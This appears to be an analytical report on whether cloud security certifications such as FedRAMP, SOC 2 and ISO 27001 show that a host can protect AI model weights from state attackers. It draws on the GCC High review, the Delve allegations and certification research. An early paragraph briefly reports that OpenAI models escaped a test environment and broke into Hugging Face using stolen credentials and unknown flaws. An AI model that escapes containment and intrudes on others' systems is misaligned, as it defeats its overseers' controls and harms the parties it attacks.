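FedRAMP's supporters can point out that the slow process also harmed security. ProPublica found that the backlog led many agencies to review products themselves, with uneven results. A security plan also goes out of date as soon as engineers change the system. In its memo, OMB asked for both automation and expertise, and automated evidence could in principle free the few experts to study the difficult parts of a system.

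The programme's director, Pete Waterman, has argued that attackers now move too fast for the old methods. In July 2026, OpenAI models that had escaped a test environment broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, using stolen credentials and previously unknown flaws. Days later, Waterman said the incident had changed cybersecurity. Nextgov's *After Hugging Face breach, FedRAMP chief tells slow-to-patch vendors to stay out* (2026) quotes him as saying "I don't want you in the federal marketplace" about companies that say they cannot fix a known, exploitable flaw exposed to the internet within days. He announced no new enforcement.

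In June the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which sets security rules for civilian agencies, ordered them to fix the riskiest flaws within three days. The usual federal deadline had been two to three weeks, according to Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026). At one agency CISA examined, only about 1% of flaws needed fixing within three days, while more than 60% could wait for the next system update. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, doubted that more than a hundred agencies could meet the three-day deadline.

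In response, FedRAMP (2026) moved the date its own rules become mandatory from June 2027 to 7 December 2026, and called the monthly scanning that most Rev5 providers still relied on "insufficient". Providers that miss the date can keep their certification under a corrective plan until 7 March 2027, after which FedRAMP will revoke it. The rules were still optional at the start of December. As of mid-November, FedRAMP had listed no postponement in its public record of changes, and Doubleday reported that month in *FedRAMP pushes new cyber vulnerability rules to keep pace with AI* that providers were rushing to adopt the rules.

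### What the repair deadlines require

A provider first rates each flaw by the harm it could do to agencies, on a scale that runs up to 5. It then judges whether an attacker could probably exploit the flaw and whether anything sent from the internet could reach it. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) sets these maximum times for flaws that meet both conditions:

| Potential harm to agencies | Class B | Class C | Class D |
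|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (worst) | 4 days | 2 days | 12 hours |
| 4 | 8 days | 4 days | 2 days |
| 3 | 32 days | 16 days | 8 days |
| 2 | 96 days | 48 days | 24 days |

A Class D provider has one day to address the worst flaws if they are exploitable but cannot be reached from the internet, and eight days if nobody is likely to exploit them. These limits apply to both Rev5 and 20x services, so they cover the hosts that hold FedRAMP High today.

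The change could make a substantial difference to a state attacker who studies a newly published fix in order to exploit machines that lack it. A host that used its full 30 days under the old rules gave the attacker a month to do this, whereas twelve hours would leave very little time.

These deadlines are less strict than the table suggests. FedRAMP says providers "should" meet them, which normally allows exceptions for good reasons, but that they "must" track and manage flaws. A provider can also meet a deadline without removing the flaw, by reducing the potential harm enough to lower its rating. For example, it could block one route to a vulnerable service, then repair the software on the longer timetable for the lower rating. Temporary measures like this are often sensible, since a rushed update can break a working system, but some flaws will remain well past the first deadline.

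The time also runs from the provider's own evaluation of the flaw, so a provider gains time if it evaluates slowly or underrates the flaw. FedRAMP has tried to limit this in *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026), which requires providers to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless there is evidence otherwise, and counts reckless or deliberate misjudgements against their certification. Critics worry that companies will race to satisfy the reporting rules without becoming more secure, according to *FedRAMP NTC-0014 new rules new expectations for cloud service providers*, a blog post by Coalfire, a firm that assesses providers.

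Rev5 providers in Class D, the High tier, must verify the state of their machines only once a month, while 20x providers in Class C, the tier below, must do so every three days. FedRAMP also recommends that Class D providers scan a sample of their machines daily, but does not require it. The most sensitive tier will have the looser requirement until FedRAMP opens 20x to Class D.

Repair deadlines do not apply to flaws the provider does not know about, such as the previously unknown flaws used against Hugging Face. The most capable attackers RAND describes have expertise years ahead of what is public. Against such attackers, a host depends on detecting the intruder after the break-in and on having built its systems so that one flaw does not give access to everything else.

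## Assessors paid by the companies they assess

Under SOC 2, ISO 27001 and FedRAMP, the host, not the customers who rely on the result, chooses and pays the assessor. An assessor who reports awkward problems risks losing the client to a more lenient firm. Problems the assessor overlooks may never be discovered, and if an intruder does get in, the host and its customers bear most of the harm.

Accountants face the same conflict when they audit a company's books, but a firm that gives in to it can lose its licence or its reputation, and a report is worth little if the client's customers reject it. GSA told ProPublica that auditors who behave ethically and do what their contracts require face no built-in conflict under FedRAMP.

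These restraints work best when customers read the reports and know the firms, but customers in the cheaper part of the SOC 2 market may do neither. According to Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (2026), software vendors that help companies prepare for an examination now refer many of them to accounting firms, and some vendors promise results in weeks or even hours. An accountant who gets clients this way depends on the client for the fee and on the vendor for more referrals. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC Engagements* (2026) warned accountants that any arrangement limiting their freedom to gather evidence or report deficiencies can threaten their independence. The accountants who complained about these vendors have an interest in the matter, because most of them work for established firms that compete with the firms receiving the referrals.

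### The review of Microsoft's GCC High

Microsoft's Government Community Cloud High (GCC High) is a version of Office 365 for agencies and contractors that handle sensitive data. ProPublica reconstructed FedRAMP's review of it from internal memos, emails and meeting minutes, and from interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors, some of them anonymous.

Microsoft had an outside assessor evaluate GCC High, as FedRAMP requires. The Justice Department then did its own evaluation, authorized the service in early 2020 and soon deployed it. In April 2020 the package reached FedRAMP, whose reviewers asked for diagrams showing how data moves between servers and where the software encrypts and decrypts it. An intruder who reaches a point where data is decrypted can copy it in readable form, even if every connection between servers is encrypted. Reviewers need to know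 where those points are to judge the controls around them.

Microsoft said that diagrams for every service would be too challenging, so FedRAMP's reviewers suggested starting with Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online. Months later, Microsoft sent a white paper on its encryption strategy that, according to a former reviewer, left out where data was encrypted and decrypted. FedRAMP then supplied a template, but Microsoft's diagrams never had the detail the reviewers wanted. Members of the review team told ProPublica that Amazon and Google routinely provided that detail.

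John Bergin, Microsoft's main contact for the review, blamed FedRAMP, which he said had no standard for the drawings, so something was always missing from them. Microsoft says it found other ways to share the information and provided "comprehensive documentation" throughout. People familiar with the technology gave ProPublica a different explanation. They said Microsoft had built its cloud services on decades-old code that its own engineers had struggled to map. Microsoft replied that it runs an unusually broad platform, that separating and hardening its systems is continuous work, and that its products meet federal requirements.

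FedRAMP knew that assessors might not want to criticize a paying client in an official report, so it encouraged them to pass on concerns in confidence. Coalfire, the first assessor of GCC High, and its replacement, Kratos, both did so in 2020, according to the former reviewer. They said it was "difficult to impossible" to get what they needed from Microsoft for a sufficient assessment. Kratos still recommended GCC High in its official assessment.

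Kratos rejects this account. It told ProPublica that it would never sign off on a product it could not fully vet, that Microsoft had submitted all the diagrams FedRAMP required, and that its conversations with FedRAMP were ordinary cooperation. Coalfire asked for written questions and then declined to answer them. Microsoft said it had always responded to requests and knew of no private warnings. GSA did not answer questions about the private channel, but said an assessor should record such problems as formal findings so the provider has a chance to fix them. FedRAMP thought Kratos should push Microsoft harder and placed the assessor on a corrective action plan, which can end in the loss of accreditation. Kratos disagreed with the decision but gave some assessors extra training.

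FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, ended the review in October 2023, a few months after Chinese state hackers had stolen email from Microsoft's lower-cost government cloud. His staff had spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 technical sessions, but still did not have the diagrams. He told Microsoft it would have to start over if it wanted an authorization.

Microsoft asked the Justice Department for help. At a meeting that December, Bergin said FedRAMP should essentially accept the findings of the department and the outside assessor. Melinda Rogers, the department's chief information officer, supported him and criticized FedRAMP's work. Bergin had a point, since FedRAMP approves the assessment firms and could have raised its doubts about Kratos with the firm. But if FedRAMP had to accept every report from an approved firm, nobody would check the firms. Rogers had a stake in the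 outcome because she had authorized GCC High and would have had to answer for a serious breach. She joined Microsoft in 2025. The company says that her hiring had "absolutely no connection" to the review and that she stands by the department's evaluation.

While the argument went on, more agencies adopted GCC High, as did defence contractors including Boeing. Pete Waterman became FedRAMP's director in the summer of 2024 and restarted the review with a new team, which set the diagrams aside and tried to examine Microsoft's evidence directly. The team reviewed only two of the many services, Exchange Online and Teams. It found fundamental problems with how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how quickly it fixed them, and reported "a lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". Microsoft says it never received this feedback. Bergin called the findings "pretty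 damning" when ProPublica read them to him.

FedRAMP authorized GCC High on 26 December 2024. The team's reason, according to its summary, was that a refusal would affect the agencies already using the service, and it judged an authorization with continued oversight to be "better value". In an attached cover report, FedRAMP listed the deficiencies, warned of unknown risks and told agencies to review the package carefully. Microsoft says it has met the conditions and stands by its products. GSA did not respond to ProPublica's written questions about GCC High, though it defended FedRAMP in general.

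The reviewers authorized GCC High even though they could not tell how secure it was. None of this proves that it is insecure, but a private company that sees only "FedRAMP authorized" in a sales document will not know about the cover report.

### The Delve allegations

Delve sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and ISO 27001. In December 2025 an anonymous email told Delve's customers that a publicly accessible spreadsheet linked to hundreds of their draft audit reports, and claimed that Delve was writing the auditors' conclusions. The anonymous post *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), written by people at several customer companies, analysed the leaked files and is the source of almost everything known about them.

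The set contained 494 SOC 2 reports, 259 of them Type II. DeepDelver found the same stock sentence about security software in 493 of the 494. The Type II reports also had identical tests and conclusions. In all 259, the auditor's section described the same four controls as untestable because nothing had happened to trigger them, and one of those conclusions was missing the same word in every report. According to DeepDelver, drafts that customers had not yet filled in already contained the auditor's tests and verdict.

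Identical wording in a report's description of the system can be innocent, since many companies start from a template. Identical wording in the results is much harder to explain. One of the four conclusions was that the company had lost no customers during the period, so the auditor could not test whether it deleted departing customers' data. If each of 259 companies independently had a 99% chance of losing no customers, there would be about a 7% chance that none of them lost any. At 95% each, the chance would be about two in a million. Delve's customers included young start-ups, which may have had few customers to lose, but all 259 reports also recorded no security incidents and no significant changes to people or roles.

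The leaked files were drafts, and an auditor could have replaced a placeholder after doing the work. DeepDelver compared drafts with published reports from several companies and found that the text was the same except for the auditor's signature. This makes it less likely that the auditors corrected the drafts in those cases, but it doesn't establish what they tested.

Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, told customers in December that the claims were false and that their reports remained valid. Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* said that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and are solely responsible for the final reports. It added that customers can bring their own auditor or choose one from Delve's network, and that compliance work inherently involves standard material. In *Delve Sets the Record Straight on Anonymous Attacks*, Kaushik and Kocalar later defended the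 company's policy templates as normal across the industry. Such templates are common, but their use doesn't explain identical test results.

In response, the AICPA announced on its *System and Organization Controls* page that it was looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor and would act against members who had broken professional standards. The notice does not name Delve or contain any findings. In late May 2026, Chio still described the allegations as unproven. The start-up investor Y Combinator has ended its relationship with Delve, according to Infinity Compliance (2026), but this does not show whether auditors tested the controls.

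The prices DeepDelver describes make thorough testing seem unlikely. Delve first quoted the author's company $15,000 for SOC 2, then lowered the price to $6,000 and included ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the whole $6,000 had gone to the penetration test, that would have been only $30 an hour. DeepDelver says that the company received only an automated vulnerability scan.

### The indictment of a former Accenture employee

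An honest assessor can also be deceived. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced the indictment of a former employee of the consulting company Accenture for allegedly misleading federal agencies about the security of the company's cloud platform and its compliance with FedRAMP. Prosecutors allege that she hid the platform's deficiencies from its outside assessors and told colleagues to conceal the "true state of the system" during demonstrations.

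She had pleaded not guilty, and the charges were still unproven when ProPublica reported on the case in March 2026. Prosecutors did not charge Accenture, which says it reported the matter to the government itself.

### Fraud, deference and missing information at a large host

An assessor who signs without testing is a bigger danger at small companies than at Amazon or Google. The largest hosts use established firms, and their customers include banks and governments that employ people to read the reports. A new GPU cloud has fewer such readers and more reason to hurry, as does the owner of a rented building or a small software supplier whose controls the host's auditor didn't examine. A developer with an excellent report from its host might therefore still be relying on a worthless one for the company that controls entry to the building.

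A host of any size could mislead its assessor, because assessors rely heavily on what staff show them. At a large host, many people may have bonuses or promotions that depend on getting an authorization in time, and a few of them would be enough to arrange a misleading demonstration.

Assessors probably defer more to larger hosts, because a very large client can supply much of an assessor's income, and staff could lose their jobs if it left. But fees explain only part of what happened with GCC High. The Justice Department and FedRAMP weren't working for Microsoft, yet both had reasons to avoid rejecting the service because agencies had come to depend on it. An AI developer locked into a long contract can end up in the same position, because its security team would find it very hard to recommend leaving.

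Missing information is the most serious of these problems for a large host, because it can cause even an honest assessor with no fear of losing the client to fail. Each of the host's engineers may understand their own service while nobody has a complete map. Attackers can make up for the lack of a map by spending more time. FedRAMP's 480 hours are about twelve working weeks for one person. RAND's OC4 class, the standard operation of a leading state, has 100 people for a year, or roughly 200,000 hours, about 400 times as much. Such a team might learn parts of the host's network better than the assessor does.

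For model weights, the developer needs a map of the path from storage to the chips' memory, including any backups, the systems that hold the keys and each place where the weights are decrypted. This is a much narrower request than FedRAMP made of Microsoft, and if a host cannot meet it, the developer has a good reason to keep its weights elsewhere.

### Would a different paymaster help?

One proposed remedy is for hosts to pay into a common fund, whose manager would choose and pay the assessors. A firm could then criticize a host without losing that host's business. If the former reviewer's account of GCC High is right, pooled fees might have put the assessors' private warnings into an official report in 2020, where the Justice Department and later customers could have read them. Kratos says it held nothing back, and if that is right, the source of its fee made no difference.

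A fund would have its own weaknesses. The largest hosts would presumably contribute the most money and want a say in running it. If its managers always hired the cheapest bidder, assessors would still have a reason to rush. An assessor replaced every year would spend much of its time learning how a complicated cloud works, while one that stayed for a decade could become too close to the host even if the host didn't pay it directly.

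Governments could instead assign the assessors, and pay them or set their fees. This would stop a host from shopping around for a lenient firm. FedRAMP's own reviewers already came close to this arrangement, because they worked for the government and Microsoft did not choose them. Their independence let them recognize the problem, and they criticized Microsoft freely, but they could not make it produce the diagrams or stop agencies from deploying GCC High during the review. They eventually authorized the service. Government assessors would also do little for a private developer unless they assessed the commercial regions where it keeps its weights.

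Assessors can already be penalized for bad work, but the checks on them are best suited to catching mass-produced reports. The AICPA relies on peer review, in which accountants from outside a firm inspect samples of its work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) describes new guidance, from May, that reviewers should not rely on a single SOC 2 file. If reviewers see signs of elevated risk, such as implausibly short timelines, they may compare about five engagements from different partners.

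A sample of five reports is enough to detect copying if a firm copies everything, because any two reports will match. The sample is less reliable if the firm copies only some of its work. If a fifth of a firm's reports come from one template and reviewers choose five at random, they will get two or more copies only about 26% of the time. If half the reports come from the template, the chance rises to 81%.

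A firm that fails peer review may have to change its quality controls or pay an outsider to review completed work. These consequences are fairly mild for a firm that never did the tests, although state boards of accountancy can also take up such cases. A new firm can also present itself to customers as enrolled in peer review before anyone has reviewed it, as the security vendor Lema points out in *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms*. People who expected a bad result could close one firm and open another. Customers can partly protect themselves by asking for a firm's latest peer review and, as IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) recommends, asking how many clients it audits each year.

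Accreditation penalties could also make assessors less deferential if approving a system they could not see became riskier than upsetting the client. FedRAMP's action against Kratos does not appear to have done that. Kratos says the action led to extra training, and Microsoft still got its authorization. Penalizing the assessor also does not stop the host from withholding information. Prosecutors can pursue a host directly if it lies, and in 2021 the Justice Department launched an initiative to use the False Claims Act against contractors that knowingly misrepresent their security. But a host is not lying if it admits that it cannot map its own systems.

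FedRAMP could have dealt with GCC High more directly by setting a deadline for the diagrams, treating their absence as a failed control, and barring new agencies from deploying the service until Microsoft supplied them. Agencies would have waited longer for tools they needed, and Microsoft would have had a stronger case for demanding a clear standard for the diagrams in advance. An AI developer can set the same condition without any change to the certification schemes, if it does so before signing the contract and moving its weights.

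## What passing a list of controls shows about resistance to attack

A clean assessment shows only that the host's controls worked when the assessor tested them, even if every assessor is honest and thorough and the host hides nothing. To conclude that the host can resist a state attacker, a buyer must also assume that every route the attacker could take has a control strong enough to stop them. Certification does not test that assumption, and there are good reasons to doubt it.

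### From a list of controls to an attacker

A large cloud has many thousands of machines and accounts, which can interact in far more ways than even a list as long as FedRAMP's High baseline can cover. The host has to protect every route to the weights, because an attacker can use any one that the list leaves open.

Assessors also tend to check controls one at a time, while attackers combine weaknesses. An assessor might confirm that engineers log in securely to their laptops, that only engineers can edit a certain script, and that only the script can copy disks. All three controls pass, yet an intruder who takes over one laptop can edit the script and use it to copy a disk. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) found a similar problem with a standard for auditing forensic DNA software. Audits could comply with the standard and still miss its goals, partly because it treated related questions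 as separate.

Most of the lists are public, so an attacker can read FedRAMP's baselines, for example, and plan around them. Keeping the lists secret would probably do more harm than good, since thousands of defenders use them and a capable state would get a copy anyway.

Finally, the usual certifications do not name an attacker. SP 800-172, another NIST publication, is a partial exception. It adds 34 requirements to a basic list of 110 and describes the effects they should have on an adversary, such as impeding or exposing them. But *Using NIST Special Publications (SP) 800-171r2 and 800-172/800-172A to assess and evaluate* (2019), which turns compliance with the two lists into scores, found no way to quantify those effects.

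Some controls, however, work even if nobody foresaw the attacker's route. If an intruder has to pass through five stages and the host has an independent 20% chance of noticing them at each, it will notice about 67% of intruders, including those who got in by a route nobody had thought of. A certification shows that the host collects and reviews its logs, but it is weak evidence that the reviewers would recognize a skilled intruder. Testing that requires a live exercise against a red team.

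### Weaknesses that survive perfect compliance

Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020), in *Compliance Cautions*, asked what could still go wrong at an organization that followed a security standard exactly. They read three US standards line by line: the tax authority's rules for protecting tax data, the payment-card industry's standard (PCI DSS), and one of the electricity industry's security standards. At least three researchers examined each standard, and the team dropped any weakness on which they did not all agree, leaving 148. Four outside experts, who each worked with one of the standards, then judged 49 of these weaknesses.

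| Standard | Controls | Weaknesses found | High or extremely high risk | Experts' verdicts on a sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax data (2016 version) | 309 | 81 | 15 | 17 confirmed, 1 plausible, 2 rejected |
| Payment cards (2016 version) | 851 | 46 | 8 | 18 confirmed, 2 plausible |
| Electricity (2014 version) | 79 | 21 | 5 | 1 confirmed, 7 plausible, 1 rejected |

"Confirmed" means that the expert had seen the problem in practice, and "plausible" that it could occur somewhere else.

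Several of the weaknesses would help a patient intruder. The tax standard did not require technicians to check a backup before restoring it, so they could restore a system that was already infected. The electricity standard required 90 days of logs, although advanced attackers can stay in a network unnoticed for years. PCI DSS covered only the part of the network that held card data, so a company could pass with no security elsewhere. After the researchers reported this, the body that maintains PCI DSS changed it in the standard's next version.

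Some rules discouraged good security. PCI DSS added extra checks for companies that had certain optional protections, so a company could avoid the checks by going without the protections. The electricity expert, who had helped write that industry's standards, said that companies could be fined for flaws they found and reported themselves, which gave them a reason not to look. He added that smaller power producers have to follow fewer controls, and that attackers can use public information to identify those producers.

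The researchers rated 60 of the 148 weaknesses as low risk. The sample they gave the experts favoured the serious ones, so the experts' verdicts may not hold for the rest. The tax and electricity experts also thought the problems were less likely to occur than the researchers did. The electricity expert explained that other standards in the same family covered some of the gaps.

Organizations can also do more than a standard requires. New York City's cyber command, where two of the experts worked, had a system that flagged every new device that joined its network, which covered a gap in the tax standard. *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022) later studied such additions. A certificate doesn't reflect them, so a host with excellent security and one that does the minimum can hold the same certificate.

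### A shop with planted flaws

Stevens and colleagues assumed that organizations complied. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, tested whether the companies that check compliance could tell if a shop complied. They built an online shop, planted 35 security flaws in it and ordered scans from six companies that certify shops under PCI DSS. A scanner could detect 29 of the flaws from outside, and the rules required the shop to fix 26 of those before it could pass. After each scan, the researchers fixed only what the company required and ordered another scan, until the shop passed.

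| Scanning company | Flaws found (of 29) | Flaws left when the shop passed |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | 21 | 7 |
| Scanners 1 and 4 | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 5 | 16 | 15 |
| Scanner 6 (not on the approved list) | 16 | 20 |
| Scanner 3 (not on the approved list) | 7 | 25 |

Scanners 1 and 4 share a row because one used the other's scanning system, although their prices were $2,995 and $495 a year. All six companies certified a shop that still sent login details over an unencrypted connection. None found the two planted flaws that let an attacker type database commands into a login form, a decades-old kind of attack.

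Rahaman and colleagues also ran a gentler scan of their own on 1,203 real shopping websites and found that 86% had at least one violation that should have disqualified them.

An automated scan is the cheapest check in the payment-card scheme, and the largest merchants also need an on-site audit. The study did not cover those audits, which are more like a FedRAMP assessment. Researchers could repeat the experiment on a SOC 2 auditor only if a company agreed to plant flaws in its own systems without telling the auditor. The results do show that a check carried out honestly can still miss many of the flaws it is supposed to find, even flaws of well-known types.

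Breaches at companies subject to a standard are harder to interpret, because many of those companies do not comply with it. *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS* (Park and Hastings, 2025) reports that only 32.4% of organizations fully complied with PCI DSS in 2022, although earlier research found that the standard can reduce card fraud. Even a breach at a certified company is ambiguous. Auditors certified the US retailer Target in September 2013, two months before a breach that exposed 40 million payment cards. The standard's controls may have been too weak, the auditors may have missed something, or Target may have let its security slip after the audit.

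### Cyber Essentials and insurance claims

Some of the best evidence in favour of control lists comes from Cyber Essentials, a certification backed by the UK government. It covers five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, user access, malware protection, and prompt updates. The standard certificate relies on a self-assessment that a certifier reviews, while Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent testing.

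Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the government commissioned, cites a 2015 study in which the controls mitigated 99% of vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit from the internet, compared with none without the controls. It also cites insurance data from 2022, when certified organizations made 80% fewer cyber claims than uncertified ones with the same policy. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has since put the reduction at 92%, based on data from the company that provides the free insurance included with the certificate. A UK government press release describes this figure as "proving it works".

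The evaluators were more cautious. Attacks are rare at any one organization and often go unreported, so they used other measures, mainly surveys of 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organizations that had never been certified. Of the holders, 82% were confident that the controls protected them against common threats. But the organizations that had never been certified were about as confident in their own security, which the evaluators attributed to overconfidence. Only 8% of holders had noticed fewer incidents since they began using the scheme to manage risks from suppliers, and 57% said it was too difficult to judge. The insurance figures are therefore better evidence about actual attacks than the surveys.

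Cyber Essentials is unusually clear about which attackers it is meant to stop. The evaluation describes people of varying skill who use tools that anyone can find online, and says the scheme does not address more advanced, targeted attacks. The UK government's *Cyber Essentials scheme* page says the scheme helps protect against "almost all cyber threats". That may be true by number of attacks, because most are crude, but an attack by a state that wants a particular set of model weights is one of the exceptions.

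The survey also included 53 organizations that held ISO 27001 but not Cyber Essentials, and 42% of them said they met only some of the five sets of basic controls. The sample is small and the answers are self-reported. Still, a developer should not assume that a host with an ISO 27001 certificate has all the basic controls in place.

### Who gets certified

Certified organizations may make fewer insurance claims because the controls work, or because careful organizations are more likely to get certified (a selection effect). According to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*, fewer than 1% of eligible UK organizations held Cyber Essentials in early 2024, so the holders could easily differ from everyone else.

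A selection effect can make certification look effective even if it does nothing. Suppose that 1% of careful firms and 5% of careless firms make a claim each year, and that certification doesn't change these rates. If 90% of certified firms are careful but only 10% of uncertified ones are, 1.4% of certified firms will claim, compared with 4.6% of the others. The rate for certified firms is about 70% lower only because more of them are careful.

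Selection alone could explain the 92% figure only if careless firms made at least 12.5 times as many claims as careful ones. That seems like a lot, so the controls probably explain part of it. Also, 35% of the holders in the evaluation's survey said they first got certified mainly because government contracts required it, and these firms may not have been especially careful beforehand.

A better test would certify firms that had not volunteered. In one case that comes close, described by the NCSC, a large UK wealth manager asked its network of more than 2,800 independent businesses to get Cyber Essentials Plus, and security incidents fell by about 80%. Self-selection matters less because the company asked all of them. But the NCSC does not mention a comparison group in its summary, and incidents might have fallen for other reasons, such as new software or extra attention from the company.

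The evidence on ISO 27001 is much weaker. PECB, a certification business, published a white paper claiming that none of the largest data breaches of 2014 and 2015 involved a company with the certificate. If one in fifty companies of that size were certified and the certificate had no effect, a list of 30 breaches would still contain no certified company about 55% of the time. In a student thesis, Pandey compared certified and uncertified organizations across 40 major breaches and identified access control, operations security and supplier relations as the most relevant areas of the standard. But calculating a breach rate would also require a count of the certified companies that were not breached. There appears to be no good public study of breach rates for SOC 2.

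Researchers also have to allow for companies that improve their security because they were attacked. If victims tend to get certified afterwards, certified companies will have worse histories even if the certificate helps. *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) examines how companies change their security products after an attack by comparing them with similar companies that weren't attacked. A similar study of certification would need the dates when each company was certified and when each breach began. The start of a breach is especially hard to date when the attacker is a state.

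### When a certificate is evidence

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, applied Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to website certificates. He showed that a certificate should increase a buyer's trust in a site only if trustworthy sites are more likely to get it than untrustworthy ones, regardless of how demanding it looks.

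He then tested this on privacy seals, which websites displayed to reassure visitors. He compared the seals' membership lists from January 2006 with safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, whose automated systems looked for spam and spyware on about half a million popular sites. Sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, were slightly less likely to be trustworthy than sites without one (94.6% compared with 97.5%). Sites with a seal from BBBOnLine, which examined applicants more closely, did better. Only 3 of the 287 were untrustworthy, although a group that small could have done this well by chance.

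TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12% of applicants did not earn the seal and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both this and Edelman's result could be true, because a site can improve and still be worse than average. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. SiteAdvisor's ratings covered spam and spyware, which TRUSTe's privacy seal did not restrict, so his figures are better evidence about what visitors took the seal to mean than about whether TRUSTe applied its own rules.

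The same formula applies to cloud hosts. The numbers here are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. Suppose that 5% of hosts can resist a top state attacker, that all of these hold a certain certification, and that 95% of the other hosts hold it too. Out of 10,000 hosts, 500 can resist and are certified, while 9,025 cannot resist and are also certified. The chance that a certified host can resist is 500 in 9,525, or about 5.2%, so learning that a host is certified raises the buyer's estimate by about a quarter of a percentage point.

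More certifications of the same kind would barely raise the estimate. If a host held three, and each gave independent evidence of this strength, the estimate would rise to about 5.8%. Assessors often check the same controls for different certifications, so the evidence overlaps and the actual increase would be smaller.

The result depends on how many hosts pass even though they cannot resist:

| Hosts that cannot resist a top state but hold the certification | Chance that a certified host can resist |
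|---|---|
| 95% | 5.2% |
| 50% | 9.5% |
| 20% | 21% |
| 5% | 51% |

A certification can be rare because few hosts apply for it, so rarity alone is not strong evidence that a host can resist attack. Many hosts have no FedRAMP High authorization because they do not sell to US agencies. If 20% of the hosts that can resist attack hold the authorization, and so do 20% of those that cannot, the chance that a host holding it can resist stays at 5%.

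The same documents can be strong evidence of whether a host can keep out ordinary criminals. Suppose 60% of hosts can do so, and 95% of those hosts are certified, compared with 20% of the others. A certified host then has an 88% chance of being able to keep ordinary criminals out, while an uncertified one has a 9% chance. A careless host is likely to fail an honest assessment because it cannot produce its access reviews or has not repaired old flaws, and ordinary criminals exploit these same lapses. An assessment is much less useful for distinguishing a host that could stop a state from one that could stop only criminals, because both will have done the paperwork and the repairs.

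### Why basic controls are still necessary

The strongest argument for certifications is that a host without the basic controls is vulnerable to all attackers, including states. A state attacker has no reason to use a secret software flaw on a host that left a former employee's account open. Closing the account forces the attacker to use a method that takes more resources and may also be easier to notice.

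Raising the cost of an attack matters because even states have limited people and money. Suppose an operation has $10 million, the budget RAND gives for its OC4 class, and each attempt has a 5% chance of success. If an attempt costs $20,000, the attackers can try 500 times and are almost certain to get in. If better controls raise the cost to $1 million, they can try only ten times, and their chance of getting in falls to about 40%, which is a big improvement for the host but still a high risk for whoever owns the weights.

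Basic controls also help defenders find skilled attackers. A security team that deals with a criminal break-in every week has little time to look into an odd login from a valid account. If updates and access rules stop most of the criminals, the team can spend more time on the few unexplained events. RAND's SL4 benchmark includes FedRAMP High, which suggests that RAND's experts saw such controls as a foundation.

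The main objection is that compliance takes up people who could be doing other security work. One organization that worked with Stevens and colleagues assigned 10% of its workforce to compliance. New York's compliance team and several technicians spent about four months preparing for a single tax-data audit. But 76% of Cyber Essentials holders told Pye Tait Consulting they had taken security measures beyond the scheme's requirements. They might have done so without certification, but their answers give little sign that certification leads organizations to do only what is required.

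A host can have the necessary controls without the certificate. A new GPU cloud may have good access rules and fast repairs before it can get a Type 2 SOC 2 report. A developer considering such a host can ask for direct evidence, such as watching an engineer request access to a production machine and seeing who has to approve it.

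## State intrusions into certified cloud providers

In May 2023 a Chinese espionage group began reading the email of senior US officials in Microsoft's cloud. It got into mailboxes at 22 organizations, including those of the commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. ProPublica reported that the officials' email was in GCC, the lower-cost version of Microsoft's government cloud, which FedRAMP had authorized.

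Much about the case is public because the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private security experts, investigated it. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) draws on interviews with Microsoft, its main rivals and several victims.

### How Storm-0558 forged its logins

When someone logs in to a cloud service, an identity system checks who they are and issues a token, a piece of data that works as a temporary pass. The identity system signs the token with a secret key, and the email service accepts tokens with a valid signature. Anyone who holds the key can therefore create tokens for any user without a password or logging in.

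The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, had a key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but postponed this. It replaced its consumer keys by hand, and stopped replacing them in 2021 after a major outage linked to the manual process. Nothing alerted staff when a key got too old, so the 2016 key still worked seven years later.

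Storm-0558 could use a Microsoft consumer key to open almost any mailbox in the world on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, including government mailboxes. Microsoft had started to publish its consumer and business keys through one shared service, but had not properly updated the software that was supposed to tell them apart. Exchange Online therefore accepted tokens signed with the wrong kind of key.

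The State Department noticed the intrusion on 15 June, a month after the first known access. Its security team had written an alert rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that flagged unusual access to mailboxes. The rule had raised false alarms before, and this activity could have passed for normal, but the team investigated and contacted Microsoft the next day. Microsoft first assumed that the intruders had stolen passwords or infected someone's device, and took ten days to discover that they were forging authentication tokens.

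The alert rule relied on a log that Microsoft sold only with a more expensive licence. The Commerce Department did not have that licence and learned of the intrusion from Microsoft a week after the State Department found it. Microsoft then switched on the extra logging, but it had not collected the earlier records, so Commerce could not fully reconstruct what the intruders did.

Storm-0558 had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The intrusion may have started before mid-May, because Microsoft normally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days and evidence of earlier access could have been lost.

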